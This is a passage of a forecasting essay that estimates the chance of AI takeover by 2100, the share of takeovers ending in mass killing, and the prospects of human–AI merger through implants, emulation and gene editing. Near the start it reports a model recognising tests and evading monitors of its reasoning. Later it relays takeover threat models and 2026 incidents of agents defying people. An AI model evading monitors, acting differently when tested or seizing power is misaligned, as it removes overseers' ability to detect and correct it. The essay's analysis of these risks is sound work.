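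The warnings may also become harder to see. OpenAI reported in November that its new GPT-6.2 Astra model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning (cited in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, good results are weaker evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. This is the most troubling recent finding for the fifth premise, because people can correct only the failures they notice.

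### The range of estimates

Informed people defend takeover probabilities from about 1% to more than 90%. Carlsmith's published totals went from 5% to more than 10%, while his lowest guesses give about 1% and his highest give 40%. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction by AI within a decade above 10%, which implies a chance of takeover at least about that high. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of takeover if somebody builds superintelligence with present methods. The UN panel declined to give a number, and Hadshar concluded that it is hard to be very confident in either direction.

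A reasonable working estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 is 10%. Carlsmith's steps give roughly that figure once the first two are updated, and so do the past cases. The two methods share some assumptions, so their agreement adds only a little support for the estimate.

The main disagreement is over the third premise, whether training can give AI goals that are good enough. In the updated calculation, raising the probability of failure at that step from 40% to 95% more than doubles the chance of a takeover, to 22%. Raising the probability of the last step, people's failure to regain control, has the same effect on the arithmetic. But the two steps are connected, because people who catch a failure early can use it to improve the next round of training. Carlsmith thinks they will probably get several such chances. Yudkowsky and Soares think the lessons from weak systems won't carry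 over to the first one strong enough to take power.

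## Estimate how many people would die after a takeover

A forecaster has to estimate how likely an AI that took over would be to kill more than half of the people then alive. That estimate determines how to split the 10% chance of a takeover between mass killing and AI rule with most people alive.

Ryan Greenblatt gave one of the few numerical estimates of how many people would die after a takeover, in the Redwood Research essay that also supplied the list's definitions of takeover and death. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. He also thinks that moderate disagreement about the death toll shouldn't change what anyone does, since a takeover would be very bad in any case. However, such disagreement does matter to a forecast that counts takeover and death separately.

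### Three routes to death

An AI might kill people to win or keep power. This is more likely if the AI is only slightly stronger than humanity, since people could then still launch missiles, sabotage its machines or build a rival AI. A far stronger AI could ignore such resistance. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. Greenblatt adds that having many rogue AIs in different situations makes it more likely that at least one would gain from mass deaths.

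Killing people could also backfire. An AI may need human allies for a while, and an early massacre would provoke a much stronger response than a slow build-up of influence. Greenblatt was moderately persuaded by a comparison with human coups, which typically kill only a small share of the population. Commenters on the forum version of the Redwood Research essay objected that coup leaders want people to rule over, and that even a regime funded by mining has to worry about sanctions. An AI with robots to do the work wouldn't need people to rule over or sell to. This makes the comparison much less reassuring, though it doesn't show that an AI would kill people if it could win without doing so.

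People could also die as a side effect of industrial growth. An AI with full power might build factories, power stations and computers so fast that the planet became uninhabitable, and people would die much as animals do when a farmer clears a forest.

An AI might also want to kill people or do something about as bad to them. Humans feature heavily in the data that AI systems learn from, so a misaligned system could end up with strange preferences about humans in particular. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its values would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of existing people. He also mentions extortion, in which an AI threatens people to pressure someone else who cares about them.

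### The argument that an indifferent AI would kill everyone

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares considers an AI that doesn't care about people at all. One might expect it to leave us alone, because it would have no particular reason to kill us and the rest of the solar system has far more energy than the earth does.

Soares replies that the AI would take energy from both living things and the Sun. It would harvest living things as long as they yielded more energy than harvesting them required. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere, the earth would freeze even if the AI never attacked anyone.

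His other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be a real threat to the first. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill everyone than to keep watch on them forever. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman answered that an AI society could assign several superintelligent guards to every human being using a trivial share of its resources. Shulman is probably right about an AI that has fully secured its position, but an AI in the middle of a takeover may not have any guards to spare.

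Soares responds to the point that humans haven't killed all the cows by noting that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented. The remaining horses survive because some people enjoy having them around. Cows survive partly because nobody yet knows how to rearrange their matter into something more useful. A superintelligence could rearrange people's matter in this way, so it would not need to trade with them or employ them.

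Greenblatt accepts that an AI with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably through industrial growth. The dispute is about whether the AI would lack such a motive. Soares deliberately left that question out of his essay, except to say that he thinks making an AI care about people a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

### What it would cost an AI to spare people

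The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that an AI could gain only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone. If the gain is that small, even a very weak preference for keeping people alive could outweigh it.

Most of what an AI would lose by keeping people alive comes from delay. The universe is expanding, so distant galaxies are passing out of reach, and an AI that sets out later will get to fewer of them. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The galaxies pass out of reach over billions of years, so a year is roughly a billionth of the time available.

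Christiano compares this with what humans spend on things they care about only slightly. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, so a billionth is about $100,000. People spend far more than that to protect wildlife, and he thinks they would also pay that much to help aliens or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight just because it is a tiny share of the Sun's output, about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. He compares leaving a gap for it in a Dyson sphere to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and notes that Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it.

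This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI would spare people just because doing so would take few of its resources. The AI would also need a reason to spare them. But refusing to give a stranger $77 is very different from killing the stranger to get $77, which Arnault presumably wouldn't do. People on Earth would be asking the AI to let them keep something they already have. Many humans treat that as a much stronger claim than a request for a gift, although an AI might see no difference.

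Soares doubts that an AI would share this kind of scruple. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he argues that human kindness depends on many details of how our minds happened to evolve. Kindness was only loosely connected with having more descendants, so evolution could have produced it in several other forms or not at all. Those details would be different in a very different mind, and the result would probably be something people wouldn't recognise as kindness.

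Christiano thinks Soares is far too confident about the psychology of machines that nobody has built. He expects that an AI's preferences would probably be messy, and that human civilisation would have created it and dealt with it from the start. He could imagine a chance as low as 50% that it would care about humans a little, but not as low as 10%.

Neither of them has direct evidence about a superintelligence. Current AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which gives Christiano's view some support, but nobody knows how much of what they learn would remain in a far more capable system.

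An AI might also keep people alive because others would give it something in return. Greenblatt suggests it could trade with aliens it meets later, or engage in "acausal trade", in which parties who never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. He tentatively attributed 60% of his optimism to trade and 40% to the AI's own concern for people. Soares grants that an AI might store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but he doesn't count on it. Buyers might also prefer stored copies to living people. Trade is the weakest part of Greenblatt's case, since there is no evidence that any such buyers exist.

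### Whether slight concern would be enough

One reader of the Redwood Research essay argued that an AI that cares slightly wouldn't normally act on it. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Likewise, an AI that slightly values the earth might value an extra galaxy far more, and a billionth of its resources could be worth several galaxies.

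Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, where the AI is willing to give up a small fraction of its resources however many it has. Humans often care in this way. Even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on earth to gain a galaxy. The reader thought this insensitivity to scale was a human quirk that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share. Much of the disagreement about the death toll depends on whether a superintelligence would care in this way, which nobody can test yet.

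Greenblatt himself lists several ways in which slight concern could fail:

- **Impatience.** If a month's delay costs the AI more than about a millionth of what it values, slight concern won't cover the cost. But an impatient AI also has less reason to attempt a long takeover, and more reason to accept a deal with people.
- **Racing.** Several AIs might compete for resources and fail to coordinate. A few days' delay barely affects the total, but it could cost one competitor a large part of its share. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.
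- **Neglect.** Human organisations rarely get round to tiny, cheap priorities unconnected with their main work, and an AI might not either.

An AI might also care slightly about the wrong thing. Soares expects that an AI which cared about something like humans would build an optimised substitute, much as a child might be content with a toy dog instead of a real one. And if a preference worth a billionth of the AI's resources is enough to save people, another of the same size, such as a wish to make the earth as orderly as possible, could be enough to kill them.

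An AI might keep people alive without preserving the earth. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the earth would take more resources than keeping people in shelters, and that storing them as uploads might take only about a trillionth of the AI's resources. Some readers therefore expected the AI to choose storage. He replied that the main drawback for the AI is the delay while it gathers everyone up, which is similar for shelters and uploads, so an AI that respected people's wishes would have little reason to upload them by force. He agreed that people whose uploads never run again count as dead.

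### Greenblatt's numbers

Greenblatt first estimates the risk from industrial growth. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and an 80% chance that a slight motive is enough. Multiplying these gives a 68%, or about 70%, chance that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough. After allowing for AIs that care a lot about people and AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people at about 25%, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

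| Route to death, given a takeover | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction die |
| A wish to kill | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| Winning or keeping power | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people die on average |

The extinction risks add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. Strictly, they shouldn't be added, because people can't go extinct twice. If the three risks are independent, the total is:

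1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) = 22.5%

The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the guesses. For the other 75% of takeovers, Greenblatt estimates that 35% of people die on average. The expected death toll is therefore:

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) = 0.51

or about half of humanity. This is an average over many imagined takeovers, so it doesn't mean that a typical takeover would kill half of all people. The same average would result if half of takeovers killed everyone and the other half killed nobody.

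The six-outcome list requires a different number, the chance that more than half of people die. In the comments on Soares's essay, Greenblatt first put the chance that an AI kills more than 99% of people at 50%. He later lowered this to 20%, with a 40% chance that it kills more than half. His 2025 figures imply something similar. If winning power has a 15% to 20% chance of killing most people, which would fit his average of 25%, the three routes together give a 41% to 45% chance.

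In a later comment on the Redwood Research essay, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of people to about 35%, and of the chance that it leads to something close to extinction to about 25%. If his other figures stay the same, about 50% of takeovers lead to mass killing, and about 32% lead to extinction or something close to it.

These results depend heavily on trade. In the same comment, Greenblatt gave only a 35% chance that an AI would care enough on its own to use a ten-billionth of its resources to keep people alive. If trade gives the AI no further reason to spare people, and its own concern is enough 85% of the time, people survive the expansion in only about 30% of takeovers. The overall chance of mass killing rises to roughly 75%. A forecaster who doesn't want to rely on trade with aliens should use a much higher figure for mass killing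 than Greenblatt does.

His figure for deaths during the takeover could also be too low. When a reader suggested that an AI might start a nuclear war, he guessed that the war would kill well under half of humanity, probably less than 25%. But if Xia, Robock and colleagues are right about the famine that would follow a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, that war alone would count as mass killing.

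### Why Levin expects far more deaths

John Clark Levin, who published a reply to Greenblatt in 2026, expects about 89% of people to die on average if AI takes over. He thinks superintelligence will probably either kill very few people or kill nearly everyone:

| Result of superintelligence | Levin's probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Between 1% and 99% of people die | 8% |
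| Fewer than 1% die | 63% |

This table covers every future with superintelligence, including those in which it never takes power. The 89% applies only to takeovers. It follows if all takeovers fall into the first two rows and those in the second row kill half of humanity on average:

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 = 0.89

On this reading, Levin gives almost no probability to a takeover that spares nearly everyone, and the 63% consists of futures in which AI doesn't take over. His disagreement with Greenblatt is therefore mainly about whether an AI that seized power would let most people live.

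One of Levin's reasons for expecting extremes is that people would fight back if they saw the oceans starting to boil. An AI willing to let billions die would therefore face desperate resistance, and either people would defeat it early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. This is a fair criticism of scenarios in which billions die passively while the rest live on. It is less convincing if the AI controls every weapon before it starts to expand, or if it first moves people into shelters, as Greenblatt suggests it could.

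He also argues that societies tend to hold up until their defences fail, and then collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they have too many patients to treat. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, and then massacres may follow. An attack by a superintelligence could follow the same pattern, particularly if it destroyed the power grids and supply chains that everything else depends on.

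Levin's comparison with plane crashes is weaker. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everybody on board, with few results in between. But a plane's passengers are all in the same crash, whereas humanity is spread over every continent. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, which is the kind of intermediate result that Levin considers rare. He could answer that a superintelligence might have far more killing power than it needed, as the nuclear powers did within a few decades of Hiroshima. That power would let it kill everyone but wouldn't give it a reason to do so.

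Levin's last argument is that AI may not behave rationally. He thinks that when today's systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a delusional or malicious persona, and that a future system might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic don't fit this description well, since the agents were mostly trying to finish a narrow task. Levin's warning is still useful, because Greenblatt's calculation depends on an AI weighing up billionths of its resources and acting on the result.

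### Whether an AI could kill everyone

An AI that wanted to cause extinction would also need the means. In a study published in May 2025, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND tested the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team looked at nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate). They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

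The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but there are too many people, spread too widely, for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone. Vermeer still says a nuclear war would be cataclysmic.

Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave one in 10,000 alive:

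8 billion × 0.0001 = 800,000

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and even this disease would leave far more than that. An attacker would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out.

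Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team concluded that some industrial gases could heat the earth enough to make all of it uninhabitable, though it was unclear how AI would play a key role. Ordinary climate change wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles.

In all three cases, the team concluded that to cause extinction, an AI would have to intend it, control key physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people while hiding its actions, and be able to keep running without human maintenance. The last requirement is a serious obstacle today, because a disaster that killed most people would probably shut down the power stations and data centres that AI depends on. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), current systems can't cause humanity to lose control.

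RAND's findings apply much less to what happens after a takeover, because the attacker in the study has to work in a world that people still run, so it must hide its plans and succeed before they stop it. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that an AI would probably gain control first, and could then take as long as it liked to kill people, by any method.

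Its example is the German invasion of the Netherlands in 1940. The bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants, and the Dutch surrendered. This shows that conquerors may not need to kill many people to win, which supports Greenblatt's view that a takeover could be fairly bloodless. But the low death toll during the conquest did not protect people afterwards. The occupiers later murdered about 100,000 Dutch Jews, roughly three-quarters of the country's Jewish population.

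The study also leaves out deaths from industrial expansion. Vermeer says none of his scenarios could happen by accident, but an AI that already ruled the world could make it uninhabitable without aiming at extinction. The study's threshold for extinction is also much higher than the list's threshold for mass killing. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every kind of environment, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. RAND's work is therefore a good reason to doubt that a hostile AI could easily cause extinction while people still held power, but only a weak reason to lower the estimate for mass killing after a takeover.

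### Splitting the takeover estimate

A reasonable working estimate is that half of takeovers would lead to mass killing by 2100, which matches Greenblatt's revised figures. Doubts about trade with aliens and Levin's arguments about collapsing defences push the estimate up. The 2100 deadline pushes it down, because Greenblatt counts extinctions up to 300 years after a takeover, and an AI that seized power in the 2090s might not have expanded far by 2100. The Observatory's patient AI, which can kill people at any time, might also still be ruling over most of them in 2100.

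If the chance of takeover is 10% and half of takeovers end in mass killing, there is a 5% chance of mass killing and a 5% chance of AI rule with most people alive. Any share from 30% to 90% is defensible, so the chance of mass killing could be anywhere from 3% to 9% even if the takeover estimate is right. Extinction by 2100 accounts for perhaps 2 or 3 of the 5 percentage points for mass killing. An AI could also kill most people in a failed takeover attempt, but this probably adds only a fraction of a percentage point.

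## Estimate the chance of merger

Merger appeals to people who fear both a war over AI and a takeover by it. If people became as capable as the machines by joining with them, there would be no rival species to fight or to surrender to. De Garis's Terrans would hate the result, but most advocates of merger see it as the safest way through. Their argument has five premises:

1. The technology arrives in time.
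2. It makes people much more capable.
3. A mind that is part human keeps pace with AI that has no human part.
4. Enough people adopt it to matter.
5. The person survives the change.

The six-outcome list counts people who willingly upload as alive, so the probability of merger doesn't directly depend on whether a person survives uploading. But that question does affect how many people would agree to merge, and whether they would be wise to.

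### Kurzweil and Altman

Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps the main dates he gave in 2005. He expects AI to reach human level by 2029. He predicts that in the 2030s, molecule-sized robots will enter the brain through its smallest blood vessels and connect the neocortex, the outer layer that handles language and abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. By 2045, he expects people to have expanded their intelligence a millionfold. He argues that our ancestors gained language and art as their neocortex grew, that the size of the skull eventually stopped this growth, and that an extension in the cloud would not have that limit.

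The robots are the weakest part of Kurzweil's case for merger. His best evidence is the falling price of computing, but cheaper computing doesn't show that a robot can work safely inside a capillary, and nobody has yet made one do so in a human brain.

Sam Altman instead argues for merger as a way to avoid conflict. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, he wrote that two species that both want to be dominant will clash, so people should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he described was that humanity would serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer). Most guesses he had heard for the date of the merge fell between 2025 and 2075, and he expected it sooner than most people did.

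He also thought merger had already begun, because phones direct what people do and search engines determine what they think. He thought it could be as simple as everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. That definition is far too loose for a forecast, since almost any future with popular AI would meet it. On the six-outcome list, merger requires AI to do a large part of a person's thinking, and it makes sense to require a direct connection to the brain as well.

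Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, identified a gap in Altman's argument, which assumes that the machines will want to bring us with them. If developers can build a superintelligence that wants to be on a team with people, they have already avoided the conflict, with or without implants. If they can't, it's hard to see why the machine would wait for people to catch up. The Nation (2026) contrasts Altman's essay with his recent, more reassuring statement that he wants tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities that replace them.

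### Implants

A brain implant records the electrical signals of nearby neurons, and software turns the signals into commands for a computer. The best-known maker is Elon Musk's Neuralink. Vance's *The Merge*, a magazine story with the same title as Altman's essay, describes how the company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, got his implant in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. Arbaugh, who cannot move below the neck, can now move a cursor by thinking about it.

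Neuralink had more than 30 participants by November 2026, when it announced that American regulators had approved a pivotal trial, according to *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026). A pivotal trial is the late-stage study that a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (Infobae, 2026) reports that only about a hundred people worldwide have implants from any company's or laboratory's trials.

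Engineers rate these devices in bits per second. For a cursor, the figure depends on how many targets a user can choose from and how quickly and accurately they choose.

| User | Year | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three participants in a Stanford study | 2017 | 3.7 |
| Arbaugh | 2024 | 9.5 |
| Neuralink's record | 2026 | 11.3 |
| Average able-bodied person with a mouse | | 8 to 10 |

The Stanford figure comes from Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*, and Arbaugh's comes from *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* on the fan site ElonX. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) gives the company's figure for mouse users. Neuralink announced the 2026 record itself, and the Indian outlet ETV Bharat notes that nobody has independently checked the claim that the record beats most able-bodied people.

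Other patients use implants to write or speak. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports typing at 22 words a minute with 1.6% of the words wrong, and Tesla Mag reports that Neuralink's users have reached 40 words a minute. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. He used his implant at home for two years without researchers present and went back to full-time work. In September, Paradromics (2026), a rival of Neuralink, announced that its first long-term patient had chatted with her grandchildren by phone.

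These results are wonderful for the patients, but they restore abilities that healthy people already have. People normally speak at around 150 words a minute. The cursor record has tripled in nine years, whereas computing power that doubled every two years would have grown more than twentyfold. After the second Neuralink operation, Musk predicted that his company would beat the world record by orders of magnitude in the coming years, but so far it hasn't come close.

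Paradromics' *Clinical Study* claims a much higher rate for its device, over 200 bits a second. The company got this result from sheep, by working out from their brain activity which sounds they were hearing. The figure measures how much the electrodes can pick up, not how fast a person can express what they want.

Progress toward recording from more of the brain is also slow. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) says that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. Even that seems high, because a thousand electrodes recording one neuron each would cover only one neuron in 86 million. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, going from a thousand neurons to all 86 billion would take more than 180 years.

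### Merge Labs

Altman co-founded Merge Labs, a company that hopes to escape this trend. It appeared in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, its first line of research combines ultrasound with engineered proteins. Electrodes reach only a few millimetres into the brain, while ultrasound can reach many centimetres and still show details a tenth of a millimetre across.

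Ultrasound of this kind bounces off moving red blood cells. Blood flow follows the activity of neurons, so the echoes carry some information about what the brain is doing. But blood flow changes more slowly than neurons fire, and a cube of tissue a tenth of a millimetre wide holds dozens of neurons. Merge Labs wants to add proteins to the neurons that would make their activity show up directly. It hasn't said how it would deliver them, though gene therapy is the obvious method. No existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and Core Memory estimates that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

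In its launch post, quoted in Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026), the company says it is thinking "in decades rather than years" and wants to avoid implants into brain tissue. It plans to begin with medical trials but has named no products. Rivals are trying simpler versions. Bridge Neurotech, with $13.5 million, wants to build a wearable ultrasound device, and Aleph published a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the skull. Aleph's image is good progress in imaging, but a two-way connection to someone's thoughts would require much more than a map of blood vessels.

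### Replacing or copying the brain

Gradual replacement would go much further than implants. Surgeons would replace the brain one small piece at a time with artificial parts that do the same job, until no biological tissue remained. Nobody has replaced a working piece of a human brain with a machine. In the closest experiment, published in 2018, researchers at Wake Forest Baptist and the University of Southern California recorded activity in the hippocampus, which helps to form memories, in people with epilepsy. When they stimulated it with patterns linked to successful remembering, scores on a memory test rose by about a third. The device helped the hippocampus but couldn't replace it. The biologist Jean Hébert hopes to replace ageing brain tissue, but with young tissue grown from stem cells rather than artificial parts.

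Brain emulation copies the brain instead. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes, trace every neuron and connection, work out how each part behaves, and run the resulting model on a computer. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in a 2008 roadmap that a fairly simple model of every neuron in a human brain would need about 10^18 operations a second. The largest supercomputers already manage that, so the main obstacles are scanning the brain and understanding how its parts behave.

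By the end of 2025, the largest brains anyone had mapped in full were those of fruit flies. The FlyWire map, published in 2024, contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the wiring into a simple computer model and used it to predict which neurons make a fly extend its mouthparts when it tastes sugar. Most of the predictions they tested were correct. But the model treats all neurons as nearly identical and cannot learn, so although it is a useful simulation of fly circuits, it is far from being an uploaded fly.

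In mammals, researchers have mapped only pieces of the brain. Teams published maps of a cubic millimetre of human cortex in 2024 and the same volume of mouse cortex in 2025. Mapping the human sample produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole human brain is about 1.2 million times larger, so the same method would produce about 1.7 zettabytes (1.7 × 10^21 bytes) for one person.

A crude extrapolation shows how far there is to go. Researchers mapped the 302 neurons of a roundworm in 1986, so the largest complete map grew 461-fold in 38 years, or doubled about every 4.3 years. A human brain needs a further 19.2 doublings:

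2024 + (19.2 × 4.3) ≈ 2107

That is just after the deadline. The estimate extends a line through only two points, so it is no more reliable than de Garis's graph of war deaths, and AI that traces neurons could make mapping much faster. But a map is only part of the job. Nearly forty years after researchers mapped the worm's nervous system, they were still struggling to reproduce its behaviour in software.

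### Rewriting genes

*The Biointelligence Explosion*, by Pearce, describes the biological route as a loop. People would enter their genetic data into narrow AI (software good at particular tasks), have it simulate possible changes, choose one, and then use their improved minds to design the next. Changing embryos and waiting for the children to grow up would take hundreds or even thousands of years to reach superintelligence, so Pearce puts his hopes in "biohackers" who edit the genes of living adults.

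Pearce's example shows why this may go slowly. Mice with extra copies of a gene called NR2B learn faster, but they also seem to be more sensitive to pain. He suggests adding a second change that dulls pain, and admits that the complications would multiply with every further edit. Proper trials in people would take decades, and he doubts that ethics committees would approve most of them.

Doctors can now treat some inherited diseases by editing genes, usually by repairing or switching off a single gene. But intelligence depends on thousands of genes with tiny effects. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated that choosing the most promising of about ten embryos would raise a child's IQ by around 2.5 points on average. A child chosen this way and born in 2026 would turn 30 in 2056.

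Pearce's superintelligent descendants would count as merger only if AI also did much of their thinking. He expects that it will, since he imagines chips that give an enhanced biological brain access to unlimited formal knowledge. People with better genes but no such chips would belong in the remainder category.

### Whether a direct connection makes anyone smarter

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom doubts that implants would do much for healthy people. Surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and most of the benefits are available without it. Someone can access a computer's memory by looking at a screen, for example. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and a large area of cortex interprets them.

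He also argues that people learn slowly because understanding is slow. Faster input wouldn't help unless the parts of the brain that interpret it got faster too, and those parts make up most of the brain. Upgrading all of them would amount to building an artificial general intelligence and putting it in someone's head.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people type, speak, play video games and solve puzzles at around 10 bits a second, even though their senses take in about a billion. They predict that a brain implant will run into the same limit. Neuralink's record of 11.3 bits a second is about where they would expect progress to slow down, so the next few years will be a good test of their view. Musk instead expects implants to increase intelligence, senses and bandwidth "dramatically", as quoted in International Business Times' *Musk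 Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability, Teases Blindsight Augment* (2026).

Another of Bostrom's objections has weakened. He pointed out that brains have no common format, so a thought from one would be gibberish to another, but AI is good at learning each brain's format. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink transferred a decoding model from one participant to another with 99% of the model unchanged, and that it outperformed the second person's existing system. That model decoded cursor movement, though, which is far simpler than a memory or an argument.

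Supporters of merger reply that a deep connection would allow kinds of thinking that screens can't. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* imagines an AI that reads the half-formed links between ideas in someone's mind and turns them into a finished essay in seconds. It compares this to the invention of writing, which made long chains of reasoning possible. Writing is a fair precedent for technology that changes how people think, but it also supports Bostrom's case because it works through the eyes and hands.

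### The brain as the bottleneck

Even a large boost might not be enough, because AI without a human part would get faster too. Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a slow component holds back a fast system. If a share *h* of the work has to pass through the biological brain, and the machine does the rest *s* times faster than a person, then:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

| Share of the work left to the brain | Machine 1,000 times faster | Machine a million times faster |
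|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 999 |

If a person still does a tenth of the work, a machine can make them at most ten times faster, however good it is. An AI working alone has no such limit. To keep up with it, the person has to do less and less of the work, until they contribute very little.

In the 2000s, strong teams of humans and computers could beat chess computers playing alone, but as the programs improved, the humans had less and less to add. In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when the person was the stronger partner and to hurt when the AI was. The people in these experiments used screens. A brain connection might improve the teamwork, but it wouldn't make a weak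 partner's judgement worth adding.

Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* reports that a Neuralink patient thinks the words "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an AI agent carries it out on his computer. A merged human and AI could divide work this way, but the human contributes only one sentence, and an able-bodied person could give the same instruction by speaking.

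Emulations would partly avoid the bottleneck, because they could run faster than a brain and copy themselves. But they would still have the design of a human mind, and an AI designed from scratch for the same hardware would probably be more efficient.

The best reply to this argument is that people don't have to be fast to have power. An elderly shareholder can control a company full of cleverer and quicker employees. But she relies on courts and police to enforce her rights, and merged people would likewise need the stronger AIs to respect theirs. Their security would then come from the AIs' good behaviour, and the implants would add little to it.

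### The grain of sand

De Garis thinks a successful merger would produce artilects anyway, and he illustrates this with his story about the baby with an engineered grain in its brain. He told Vice that a grain of sand would out-compute the brain "by a factor of a billion or something". He assumed there that each atom would switch a trillion times a second. At that rate, a grain half a millimetre across, with about 10^19 atoms, would perform 10^31 operations a second, or 10^15 times his estimate for the brain. On either figure, the brain does a negligible share of the child's processing, so he counts the child as an artilect.

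A small share of the computation need not mean a small share of control, because a tiny human part could in principle set the goals for an enormous machine. The hypothalamus, which helps to regulate hunger, thirst and sex, makes up about 0.3% of the brain's weight, yet people use the rest of the brain to plan meals and find partners. Musk has made a similar comparison, describing AI as a further layer on top of the ones people already have.

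The hypothalamus, however, evolved together with the cortex over millions of years, and neither can survive without the other. The grain would come from a factory, with whatever goals its training had given it, and might run well without the baby. So de Garis is wrong that size alone makes the hybrid an artilect, but right that the human part might not be in charge. The result would be merger if the grain's goals came from the person. If they didn't, the result would be a misaligned AI in a human body, and a world in which such hybrids held all the power would count as a takeover. Connecting an AI to a brain therefore doesn't solve the problem of getting its goals right, and it gives a misaligned AI a new way to influence people.

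### Who would agree to it

Few healthy people currently want a brain implant. Will Biederman, who designed a chip that Neuralink licensed and now runs Bridge Neurotech, told Infobae that nobody really wants a hole in the head. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 78% of American adults said they would not want a chip implant to improve how their brain processes information, and 56% said widespread use would be bad for society. Many more people might accept a safe wearable device. Attitudes could also change once people see others using the technology, as happened with IVF and smartphones.

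Competition may lead more people to merge with AI than enthusiasm does. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) says that investors and entrepreneurs expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. An employee whose colleagues had all done so might feel they had little choice. Hyperdimensional supports a right to refuse but raises the concern that this may not be possible.

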